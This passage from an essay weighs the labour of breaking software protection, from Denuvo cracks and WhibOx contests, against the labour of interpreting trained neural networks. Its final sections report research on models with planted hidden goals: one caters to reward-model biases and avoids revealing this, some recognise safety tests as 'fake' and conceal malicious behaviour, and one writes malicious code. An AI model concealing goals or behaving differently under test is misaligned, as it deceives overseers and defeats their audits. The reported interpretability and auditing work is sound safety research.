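The students worked from source code, on the assumption that a good attacker can recover something nearly as readable from the binary. That assumption is reasonable for flattening but not for virtualization, where a decompiler mostly shows the interpreter. Regano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which measurements taken from source code did not predict how long attackers were delayed when they worked from binaries. They also cite a student experiment in which moving part of a program to a server lowered the success rate and lengthened attacks, which makes the pattern in the Aspire challenge a little more credible.

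The makers of Tigress publish challenge programs and require solvers to estimate the person-hours each solution took. Solvers have to recover readable source code for all five programs in a challenge, which favours automated attacks over one-off manual work. The challenge with two levels of virtualization has been solved, for a prize of 100 dollars. One with two levels of just-in-time compilation, in which the program writes its own machine code as it runs, is still listed as open. The list gives a difficulty rating for each challenge, but not the hours that solvers reported.

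### Contests with an exact clock

The WhibOx contests measure how long attacks take far more precisely than news reports about games do. Designers submit a program that hides a cryptographic key, anyone may download it, and the organisers record when somebody extracts the key. The first two editions used AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. In 2017, programs had to be plain C code of up to 50 megabytes and take no more than a second to run on average (Treff, 2019, *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates*).

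The 2017 edition ran from 15 May to 24 September and received 94 programs. Attackers broke all of them. Only 13 lasted more than a day, and the strongest lasted 28 days.

Some programs were still unbroken when the 2019 contest closed, so their survival times are censored, like those of games whose publishers withdraw Denuvo. No entry could be observed for more than the contest's 156 days. Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg finished first among the designers with 3,308 points, and the runner-up had 728, according to the final scoreboard of WhibOx (2019).

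The 2021 edition changed the target from AES to ECDSA, an algorithm for digital signatures, so its results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Designers submitted 97 programs, and 37 attackers or teams broke every one within 35 hours. There was hardly any published research on how to hide an ECDSA key. *Attacks Against White-Box ECDSA and Discussion of Countermeasures* explains that such programs are especially vulnerable to fault attacks, in which someone disturbs a calculation while the program runs and uses the incorrect output to work out the key. The organisers kept the same target for a fourth edition in 2024.

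The choice of algorithm probably explains more of the difference than improvements in attacks over two years. Designers had practised on AES by 2019, whereas in 2021 attackers could use the same family of weaknesses against many entries.

Even these figures measure elapsed time, not labour. Entrants could stay anonymous and say nothing about their methods, so nobody knows how many people worked during those 28 days, or for how many hours. The 94 breaks of 2017 may not have been 94 separate efforts either, because one automated attack may open many programs. Treff distinguishes such attacks, which need little or no reverse engineering, from those that need manual work. WhibOx attackers also knew exactly which algorithm each program implemented, whereas someone attacking code protected by VMProtect usually has to find out what it does first.

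### Language models as analysts

Language models could save much of this labour if they could turn protected code back into readable code. *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (2025) compares this task to translating between human languages. The readable version a model produces can still be wrong.

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tests models on decompiled code, the C-like text that a decompiler reconstructs from a binary. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, mostly tidied the code. On code with bogus branches, it raised the score for matching the original's wording from 33 to 49 per cent and reduced one measure of reading difficulty by 41 per cent, but the score for preserving the original's meaning rose only from 71 to 73 per cent. Where the obfuscator had replaced simple operations with longer equivalents, the score for meaning rose by about a tenth of a percentage point.

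*OASIF* covers commercial virtualization directly. It gives success rates for a 14-billion-parameter version of the same model, first alone and then with the OASIF framework, which helps the model interpret obfuscated instructions:

| Protector | Model alone | With OASIF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code Virtualizer | 43.5% | 59.4% |
| VMProtect | 32.9% | 49.8% |
| Themida | 8.7% | 14.5% |

Themida's low figures are surprising because VMProtect often needs several handlers where Themida uses one. The likely reason is that Themida's handlers are about three times as long and padded with junk code, which a language model has to read through much as a person does.

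A success rate near 50 per cent is also less useful than it sounds. Suppose a model translates each instruction correctly half the time, and its errors are independent. The chance of getting a function of 20 instructions entirely right is

0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000001

or one in a million. VMPredator, which calculates with algebraic unknowns, recovered programs of that length almost every time. Models may be more useful for choosing where to look or for writing analysis tools, where an analyst can discard a bad suggestion.

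These scores are weak evidence of how well the best systems available in late 2026 would do. Qwen2.5-Coder is a small model from 2024, and *OASIF* reports that, with the framework, it matches or beats only some closed models on VMProtect. Stronger models would probably score higher, but it is unclear by how much.

Checking the output takes labour too, because an attacker doesn't have the original source to compare it with. He can run the recovered and protected functions on the same inputs, but this may miss an error that appears only on a rare input. If half the translated instructions are wrong and he can't tell which, he may have to review them all.

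Defenders have also tried language models. In *ShieldedCode*, Mo, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained one to write virtualized code. Its first attempt was correct 26.95 per cent of the time at the level they call L0, compared with 22.58 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A protector must preserve a program's behaviour every time, so a model that fails on nearly three attempts in four could not replace a tool that follows fixed translation rules.

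None of these results is a crack of a commercial product. Denuvo cracks came quickly in 2026. The cracker voices38 attributed his speed to tools he had built, and it is not known whether a language model helped him write them.

### From days to person-hours

For a few attacks, the published facts allow a rough estimate:

| Attack | What is known | Assumption | Person-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
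| Aspire professionals | Six people, three programs, 30 days full-time | 22 working days of 8 hours, two people per program | about 350 allowed per program |
| Heumann on Hogwarts Legacy | Five months | 10 to 40 hours a week | about 220 to 870 |
| voices38 on one game, with existing tools | About two weeks | 40 to 80 hours a week | about 80 to 160 |

Each row depends heavily on its assumption. The Aspire companies kept their team sizes secret, and the figure of six comes from De Sutter and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Aspire studies. It is also a budget, so it doesn't show how long any one break took. Heumann may have worked evenings or full days. Even 870 hours comes to only 26 minutes for each of his 2,000 hooks, so he probably automated much of the work or found that many of the hooks were alike.

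The figure for voices38 leaves out the time he spent building his tools, which may be the largest item of all. If the tools take T hours to build and each of n games then takes m hours, the average per game is

m + T/n

If m is 80 hours and T is 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the first game takes 1,080 hours. The average falls to 180 hours per game over ten games, and to about 118 over the 26 games in Denuvo's lawsuit. Nobody has published a value for T, and part of that work must be repeated whenever a new version of Denuvo makes the tools obsolete.

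Failed attacks are rarely reported publicly, so averaging the hours spent on successful ones tends to give too low a figure, just as averaging the survival times of cracked games can.

The published research doesn't give enough information to estimate, even roughly, how much labour it takes to break VMProtect or Themida. It reports how long some analysis tools take to run and how much code they contain, but not the months or years of study that may have preceded them.

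## Why do publishers buy protection that they expect to fail?

Publishers buy Denuvo to delay piracy during the weeks when a game earns most of its money. Its maker aims for at least 60 days without a crack, and had version 5.0 ready before crackers broke version 4.8. Whether Denuvo is worth buying depends on how much revenue the delay saves and what the licence costs.

### What an early crack costs

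William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated the savings in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published in Entertainment Computing. He analysed 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to heise's *Games*. Publishers rarely release weekly sales figures, so he used Steam's user reviews and player counts as a proxy for sales, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

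He compared a game's sales after a crack with an estimate of what it would have sold without one, based on comparable games that were still uncracked. Suppose a game sells 10,000 copies in its second week and is then cracked, and that sales of uncracked games typically fall by 40 per cent between the second and third weeks. Without the crack, the game should sell 6,000 copies in its third week. If it sells only 4,800, the crack has apparently reduced that week's sales by 1,200 copies, or 20 per cent.

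Over a game's whole run, the loss depends heavily on when the crack arrives. The percentages below are Volckmann's, as WN Hub gives them, and the dollar amounts apply them to a game that would have earned its publisher 10 million dollars if Denuvo had held:

| Crack arrives | Loss of total revenue | Loss on a 10-million-dollar game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the first week | about 20% | 2 million dollars |
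| After six weeks | about 5% | 500,000 dollars |
| After twelve weeks | near zero | near zero |

Delaying a crack from the first week to the sixth therefore saves this publisher $1.5 million, or about $300,000 a week. Each of the next six weeks of delay saves about $83,000. After that, delay is worth almost nothing, and Volckmann saw "little justification" for keeping Denuvo longer than three months, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*.

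The simplest explanation is that games sell most of their copies early. If a crack cuts sales by a fifth in every later week, a crack at six weeks costs 5 per cent of the total when a quarter of the revenue is still to come:

0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

That is plausible for a big release. But the same reasoning implies that almost no revenue remains after week twelve, which is hard to believe of games that sell at a discount for years. Late buyers may be less tempted by piracy, or the method may be too imprecise to detect small losses.

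Press reports differ on the overall average loss. Slashdot puts it at 19 per cent. heise gives a mean of 15 per cent and a median of 20 per cent for revenue in the first twelve weeks, while HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money* applies the same two figures to total revenue. If only first-week cracks cost as much as 20 per cent, that median can hardly describe every cracked game, and more likely describes what a game has at stake on release day. The figures by week are safer to use because they are consistent across the reports.

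### How reliable is the estimate?

Reviews and player counts are an imperfect proxy for revenue. They treat a copy sold at half price the same as one sold at full price. A crack could also change how people review a game without changing how many buy it, for example by starting an argument about copy protection that prompts existing owners to post reviews.

The comparison also works only if the timing of a crack is effectively unrelated to how well the game would have sold without it. If crackers preferred games whose sales were about to collapse anyway, the comparison would wrongly attribute the collapse to the crack. Volckmann looked for this and found no characteristic that explained why some games were cracked sooner. According to heise, neither more expensive games nor better-reviewed ones were cracked any faster, and TechSpot reports that the timing looked random.

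That finding is easier to believe because the Denuvo version a game used and the crackers active that year have little to do with the game's price or quality. But Empress let her followers vote on her next target, and they presumably didn't vote at random. With only 86 games, a moderate preference for popular titles could also go unnoticed.

Every game in the study had Denuvo, which is a bigger problem for a publisher deciding whether to buy it. Volckmann compared games whose protection failed early with games whose protection held, but not with games that had no protection. His figures therefore leave out any cost that Denuvo imposes from the day of release, such as lost sales to customers who refuse to buy games that use it. Players rate games with Denuvo worse than games without it, according to Rotterdam School of Management research mentioned in the school's *Studie*. The worse ratings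 make some lost sales likely, though they don't prove them.

### Comparing the delay with the fee

Denuvo doesn't publish its prices, and the best public evidence of them is a contract with the German studio Crytek that leaked in 2020 after a hack. TechSpot reports that executives of both companies had signed it. bit-tech's *Crytek paid Denuvo €140,000 for 12 months protection* says only that the document "appears" to be their agreement.

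To protect the remastered version of the game Crysis, Crytek was to pay €140,000 for the first twelve months and could then extend the protection for €2,000 a month. TechPowerUp's *Denuvo DRM Pricing Structure Specific to Crysis Remastered Leaked* (2020) lists extra charges of €60,000 if the game passed 500,000 activations in 30 days and €10,000 for each additional online shop. Prices may have changed since, and a publisher with many games can probably negotiate.

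At the exchange rate of late 2020, €140,000 was roughly 165,000 dollars. Suppose the publisher of the 10-million-dollar game expects a 30 per cent chance of a crack in the first week, a 20 per cent chance of one after six weeks, and a 50 per cent chance that the protection holds for at least twelve. The expected loss is

0.3 × 2,000,000 + 0.2 × 500,000 = 700,000 dollars

Without protection, pirates would have the game on the first day, and the publisher would presumably lose about 2 million dollars. On these odds, Denuvo saves 1.3 million dollars, roughly eight times the basic fee. The fee would pay for itself on a game that earned only about 1.3 million dollars. So a publisher can have good reason to buy protection every time, even knowing that it fails in the first week three times out of ten.

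The result depends more on how many buyers Denuvo drives away than on its fee. With Denuvo, the game would bring in an expected 9.3 million dollars, or about 9.1 million after the fee, compared with 8 million without it. Every 1 per cent of buyers who stay away because of Denuvo costs the publisher 93,000 dollars, so losing about 12 per cent of them would erase the advantage. Nobody seems to have measured how many stay away. The share is probably well below 12 per cent for most games, since players who complain about Denuvo often buy the game anyway, but this is a guess.

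The hypervisor bypass weakens the case for buying because it can give pirates a copy on release day. Volckmann's data end in 2022, three years before the bypass appeared. Many people won't switch off Windows's defences to run it, though, so a bypass probably costs fewer sales than a crack. Take a game with a bypass at release and a crack after six weeks, and suppose that a third of would-be pirates accept the bypass while the others wait. The loss would be

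1/3 × 20% + 2/3 × 5% = 10%

which is half the loss from a first-week crack. Denuvo would then still save the publisher a million dollars in the example. If nearly everyone accepted the bypass, it would save almost nothing.

Phantom Blade Zero reportedly had a Denuvo bypass at release, but it had still sold more than 4 million copies by early November 2026, according to eTeknix. That total includes console sales, and nobody can know how many more copies the PC version would have sold if Denuvo had not been bypassed.

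### Why some publishers remove Denuvo and others keep it

Volckmann's figures suggest removing Denuvo after about twelve weeks. TechSpot reports that Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix remove it from some games after launch, though often later than twelve weeks.

The flat fee in Crytek's contract covered a whole year, so removing Denuvo after six months would have saved nothing. That doesn't fit InternetUA's explanation that publishers remove it to save on the licence. Either other publishers pay for shorter periods, or they remove Denuvo for different reasons, such as pleasing players who had held off buying.

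The later charge may also explain why some games keep Denuvo for years. At €2,000 a month, the protection breaks even if it saves only 2 per cent of the revenue from a game that still earns €100,000 a month. To remove it, the publisher would also have to prepare and test a new version of the game. Pirates could then copy the game with no effort, whereas an old protected game may go uncracked for years before a cracker takes an interest in it.

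### Using the law to buy more time

So few people can crack Denuvo that stopping one of them could delay piracy more than a software update would. Denuvo tried this in 2018, when it brought a case against Voksi, the Bulgarian hacker who had bypassed its protection on Doom in 2016. USgamer's *Anti-Tamper Software Maker Denuvo Files Lawsuit Against DRM Hacker Voksi* reported that the Bulgarian authorities had shut down his group, REVOLT. Voksi told PC Gamer, in *Denuvo brings legal action against one of its biggest enemies*, that he hoped to settle out of court.

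But other crackers were still working, and removing Voksi made little visible difference to how long games went uncracked. By 2026 there were far fewer crackers, so a successful case might have had more effect.

Denuvo sued voices38 on 14 September 2026, a week after his latest release, as GSMinfo reported. The company doesn't own the copyright in the games it protects, so it couldn't sue him for infringement. It sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that prohibits bypassing a digital lock on a copyrighted work and lets anyone harmed by the bypass sue. Van der Sar believes this was Denuvo's first lawsuit against a cracker in a US court (*Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*).

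The complaint lists 26 games. Denuvo wants damages and an injunction barring voices38 from circumventing its protection in any "past, present, or future video game", as VGC quotes it. The future games matter most to Denuvo's customers, because protection can do little more for games that are already cracked.

The suit may also have frightened people it didn't name, including the bypass group DenuvOwO. The evidence is thin. Tamindir's *Denuvo, Oyunları Crack'leyen Hacker'ın Peşine Düştü* cites Discord screenshots in which a member agreed that the decision to disband had to do with the case. GSMinfo adds that a popular forum removed its links to the group's games and banned some members, presumably to reduce its own legal risk.

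Volckmann's figures imply that a month-long pause in releases like voices38's would be worth about $1.2 million to a newly released $10 million game. But nobody has confirmed that the lawsuit caused the pause. GSMinfo points out that voices38 may have had personal reasons or been working on newer versions of Denuvo. He had written on Reddit that everything would continue as normal.

### The search for voices38

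Denuvo can't formally deliver the lawsuit to voices38 until it knows who he is. It had found a Discord account, a Reddit account and seven Steam accounts that it believed were his. Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam, refused to hand over user data without a legal order, and Discord did not reply. Denuvo then asked the court for permission to send subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for information. It cut its list of data requests from 46 to nine after criticism, and the court approved those nine in October (Frank, 2026, *Denuvo gegen Voices38*).

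Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that the subpoenas did not reveal voices38's name. Discord had only the record of a deleted account, with no email address, phone number or IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). Valve supplied data on all seven Steam accounts, but they had seven different email addresses and various billing names. Their billing and login data pointed to countries including Germany, Brazil, India, Kazakhstan and the United States.

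One Steam account, created the day the Discord account was registered, looked more promising. Most of its logins came from Germany. On 16 October 2026, the day the court approved the subpoenas, somebody changed its email address to "Terminated" and its player name to "[deleted]". Denuvo argues that this shows voices38 knows about the lawsuit. He denies that any of the seven accounts are his, according to IT之家's *Denuvo 追查破解者 voices38 身份未果* (2026).

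Reddit handed over nothing and raised eleven objections, including one based on the constitutional right to free speech. It had won on that ground in 2023, when a judge refused to let film producers identify Reddit users who had discussed piracy (Gizmodo, *Judge Says Reddit Doesn’t Have to NARC on Users Who Discussed Torrenting*). But those users were only potential sources of evidence against an internet provider. Denuvo probably has a stronger argument, because the account in this case may belong to the defendant himself.

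In late November, Denuvo asked for 90 more days, until 15 March 2027. It wants to pursue the email and internet providers behind the Steam accounts, a private site where voices38 distributes his releases, and the cryptocurrency addresses he publishes with them. Each step needs further permission from the court or a legal process abroad.

Even without knowing who voices38 is, Denuvo would find it easier to get accounts and download links taken down if the court ruled against him by default and granted the injunction. His cracks would be harder to find, but he could still make them. He resumed cracking in October, and in November a new Reddit account, "v0ices38" with a zero for the first "o", announced the crack of Phantom Blade Zero.

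## What has it cost to read the weights of trained networks?

Publishers pay Denuvo to make a game's code hard to read, whereas language models are hard to read without their developers intending it. When current methods work, researchers can spend a few hours and trace how a language model answers one short question. The networks researchers have come closest to explaining completely are tiny and do a single task.

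### How training sets the weights

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and, in the simplest design, passes the total on only if it is positive. Anyone with a network's file can see every weight, and the arithmetic that combines them is standard, but the file doesn't record what any weight is for.

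Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. Take a network with a single weight w that predicts w × x. One training example has x = 2 and the right answer 6, and w starts at 1. The prediction is 2, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is the rate at which that error changes as w changes:

2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16

The minus sign means that raising w lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, training adds 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 to w. The prediction rises to 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. After another step, w is 2.28 and the error is about 2.07. Further steps bring w very close to 3.

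Training adjusts billions of weights in a large network this way, all at once, guided only by the error. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and predicts a × b × x, when the right answer is 3x. Weights of 1 and 3 give the right answer, but so do 2 and 1.5, or −1 and −3. Training stops at whichever pair it reaches first, because no step favours the pair a person would find easiest to explain. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that models learn as inscrutable to their developers.

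### Three features in two neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes a network harder to read. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across all of them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied superposition in small artificial networks.

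Here is an invented case with two neurons and three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Recipes | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph, the three features' pairs of numbers are arrows 120 degrees apart. To check for a feature, a later part of the network multiplies the two neurons' values by that feature's pair of numbers and adds the results. For an English recipe, the neurons' values are −0.5 and 0.87. The score for recipes is 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1, and the scores for French and rain are both about −0.5. The network discards negative scores, so only the recipe score remains.

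For a French recipe, the two patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87. French and recipes each score about 0.5 and rain scores −1, so the network still picks out the right two features, at half strength. For a French recipe that mentions rain, the patterns cancel to zero and the network loses all three features. The scheme therefore depends on most features being absent most of the time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that the toy networks fitted more features when the features were rarer.

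An analyst who watches only neuron 2 sees a positive number for recipes, a negative one for rain and zero for French. Interpreting these values requires finding the three directions, which aren't labeled in the weights. VarMerge, the obfuscation that packs several variables into one number, does something similar on purpose, but anyone who knows its rule can recover the values exactly.

Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people who are only slightly famous, presumably more such people than the models have neurons. A larger model isn't necessarily easier to read, because even arbitrarily large models can hold many of their features in superposition. It is still a hypothesis that superposition accounts for much of the difficulty of reading real models, though most of the methods below are based on it.

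### A network that adds on a clock

The best-known complete analysis is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues. They trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the type of network behind language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 126 − 113 = 13. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that the network was trained only on examples and was not given the rule.

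At first the network memorised the training examples, so it answered them perfectly but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. Much later its accuracy on new sums rose sharply, a delayed improvement called grokking. By then it had learned a method based on angles.

If the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a clock face, 3.19 degrees apart, then 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2 degrees. These angles add up to 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the position of 13. A full turn is equivalent to subtracting 113, so no separate subtraction is needed.

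The network doesn't add angles directly. It represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle and combines them with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

For 55 and 71 this gives (−1.00 × −0.69) − (0.08 × −0.72) = 0.75, which is the cosine of 41.4 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by how close its angle is to the angle of the sum.

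With one clock, the right answer, 13, would score 1 and 14 would score 0.998, so a little noise could make the network output 14. The network therefore uses several clocks that turn at different speeds. On a clock that turns 40 times as fast as the first, 13 and 14 are 127 degrees apart, and 14 scores −0.61. Adding the scores from these two clocks gives 2 for 13 and 0.39 for 14.

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues looked for it at earlier points in training. They measured how well the network did with only the finished method's frequencies left in, and again with only those frequencies removed. Both measures changed steadily before accuracy on new sums jumped. The network had been building the general method for some time, but noise from the memorised answers overwhelmed it until late in training, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains.

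Later work has extended the result, but not to anything like a language model. *A Toy Model of Universality* applied the analysis to other mathematical operations, where ordinary sines and cosines don't apply. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found two different algorithms for the same sums, which they called "Clock" and "Pizza". An explanation of one network may therefore not fit another trained on the same task. Why training produces these algorithms remains an open problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still treats grokking as the most complete demonstration of this way of tracking what a network learns.

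This comes close to describing a whole model. But everything the model can do fits in a table of 113 rows and 113 columns, so researchers can check the explanation against every case.

### Tracing one answer through a production model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds in a messier way. Given 36 + 59, it calculates the rough size of the sum and its last digit in parallel. When asked how it got the answer, it describes carrying the 1, as taught in school.

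Anthropic found this by circuit tracing, a method it published in March 2025. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) dealt with superposition by training a second network, a transcoder, to stand in for the model's neurons. The transcoder has far more features than the model has neurons, and only a few are active at any time, so each feature can be represented separately. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

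For a given prompt, software works out which active features strengthened or weakened which others, from the prompt's words to the answer. The resulting attribution graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Removing the least influential features typically leaves a tenth of them and reduces what the graph explains by about a fifth. Researchers then group related features by hand and test the result by suppressing a group in the original model.

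Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". Their graph of the connections between features also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

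Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in such a graph in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that picture can take longer. In its summary, Anthropic gives a figure of a few hours for prompts of only tens of words.

Those times apply when the method works, and it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. If failures took as long as successes, each success would take four to eight hours, excluding testing. The real figure is probably lower, because a researcher can abandon a hopeless graph early.

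Training the transcoder is an extra cost, but researchers need to do it only once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor for Google's open Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,844 hours for the one with 9 billion. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that is roughly $500 and $9,600. The larger model's transcoder costs 18 times as much partly because the estimate is for one with more features, trained on more text.

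This work gives researchers an incomplete account of the model. In tests on a small research model, the version built from transcoder features predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original only half the time. The tests left out cases where the original gave its prediction a probability of at least 80 per cent. For an individual prompt, the method adds corrections that make the two versions' outputs match, but nobody can interpret the corrections. For one disguised request for malware, they made up almost the whole graph for the disguised words, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

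The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. Attention is the mechanism that moves information from one word to another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it leaves out the more interesting part, which is how the model located that earlier mention.

Each successful graph therefore only partly explains one behaviour on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

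### Looking for a planted goal

In one case study, Lindsey and colleagues examined a version of Claude that Marks and colleagues had trained to please reward models, which are automatic graders that help to train language models. Marks's team gave it invented documents about the graders' supposed biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate, and trained it to cater to some of them. They also penalised it for mentioning those biases. Anthropic reports that the model tended to avoid revealing its goal when asked, but that interpretability methods exposed features connected with that goal.

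One such feature had responded almost only to text about the invented research. In conversations with a user, it responded to all 100 short questions and statements. Without the conversation format, it responded to only one of them.

Suppressing this and related features cut the chance that the model would add an unrequested rhyme after a poem from about 48 to 12 per cent. In samples of 50 answers about law schools, it cut the share ending with advice to call 911 from 42 to 6 per cent, and the share ending with advice to vote from 56 per cent to zero.

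The researchers found one planted property, and they knew what it was before they started. The experiment is good evidence that the goal left readable traces, but it doesn't measure how long someone without that knowledge would have to search.

*AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test for such searches. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not reveal when asked directly, and an AI agent that investigates them with different sets of tools. The most effective tools worked from outside the model, using other language models to send it many varied prompts. Hidden behaviours were easier to find when models had learned them from synthetic documents than from demonstrations. The reward-pleasing model learned about its graders partly from synthetic documents, so it may have been one of the easier cases.

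### Training a network to be readable

OpenAI tried to remove the problem during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand survived. With so few connections per neuron, a network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

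The researchers trained the networks on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks of similar ability. The researchers then picked three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which took roughly a day of work each.

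One circuit determines whether a string in the program should end with a single or double quotation mark. It has 12 parts and 9 connections. At the opening mark, one signal records that there is a quotation mark and another records which kind. When the string has to close, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. In an invented example, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 symbols but only 0.02 among 100. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would make the network omit a bracket. Both this network and ordinary networks of similar ability made that mistake. Correctly predicting a mistake nobody had seen is stronger evidence of understanding than plausible labels.

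A day is much less than the two weeks voices38 said he took to crack a game, but that day's work explained only a single choice between two symbols. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit also do other work. They have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation covers only nine.

These sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary networks of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. They suggest using sparse networks to interpret ordinary ones on narrow but important tasks, such as deception, and have tried a first version on simple Python tasks.

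A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained individually. The same wasn't true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary network used for comparison.

### Words that the model is ready to produce

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) uses a method called the Jacobian lens. Without tracing a circuit, it measures which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

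A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here it records how much each number in the model's last layer changes when someone slightly changes each number in an earlier layer. On a single prompt, the table would partly reflect what that prompt does with a concept. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over a thousand prompts, which gave them one table J for each layer. To read an internal state h, they multiply it by J and then by U, the model's own table for turning its last layer into words. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores are

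U × J × h

and the words with the highest scores serve as a description of the state.

When told to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted to five. Inside the model, the lens detected "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness".

In safety tests, the lens sometimes detected "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Deleting those representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. The researchers also tried the lens on two models with planted faults. It detected "reward" and "bias" in a model that had learned to produce answers that reward models score highly, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that had learned to write malicious code.

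The lens works on any prompt and needs no separately trained transcoder, so it covers far more situations than a single attribution graph. But it captures only part of the model's computation in each one. It detects only concepts that the model can express as a single token (a word or piece of a word), and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. When Anthropic blocked the representations that the lens reads, Claude still spoke fluently, recalled simple facts and used correct grammar, so the lens mostly misses whatever produces those abilities.

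### Letting language models do the reading

Much of the human labour in circuit tracing goes into grouping features, and language models can now do this for cents. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to describe each feature in a graph and then sort the descriptions into groups. In tests on Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, the method found a group for the middle step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture structure that people had already found.

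They also ran it on 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences. Another model picked the ten most promising, and the researchers found two of those worth reporting. At about five cents a graph, each finding cost roughly $25, excluding selection and checking.

*ADAG* (2026) automates every step from tracing to description, and works with a model's own neurons instead of a transcoder's features. Two other papers report the price of describing a single feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has an agent revise its description over four rounds of tests, while *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) writes one description per feature and then grades it.

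| Task | Cost | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe one feature with a cheap model, four rounds of tests | $0.006 | *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery* |
| The same with a frontier model | under $0.13 | *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery* |
| Describe and grade one feature | about $0.0235 | *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* |
| Annotate a graph of 40 to 80 features | about $0.05 | Patel and colleagues |
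| Annotate a graph of about 585 features | about $0.60 | Patel and colleagues |

Each feature costs little to describe and grade, but a single prompt activates thousands of them. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* counted an average of 5,190 per prompt in the same Gemma model. Describing and grading them all would cost about $122 per prompt, so the paper keeps at most the 100 that matter most, which lowers the cost to about $2.35.

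It is harder to know whether the explanations are right. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small networks built from known programs, so the right answers were available. The agents had to explain the parts of each circuit but didn't have to find the circuit. The best of four models chose the right role out of five for 79 per cent of the parts, while always choosing the most common role would have scored 44 per cent. Written descriptions of the parts scored at most 0.59 out of 1.

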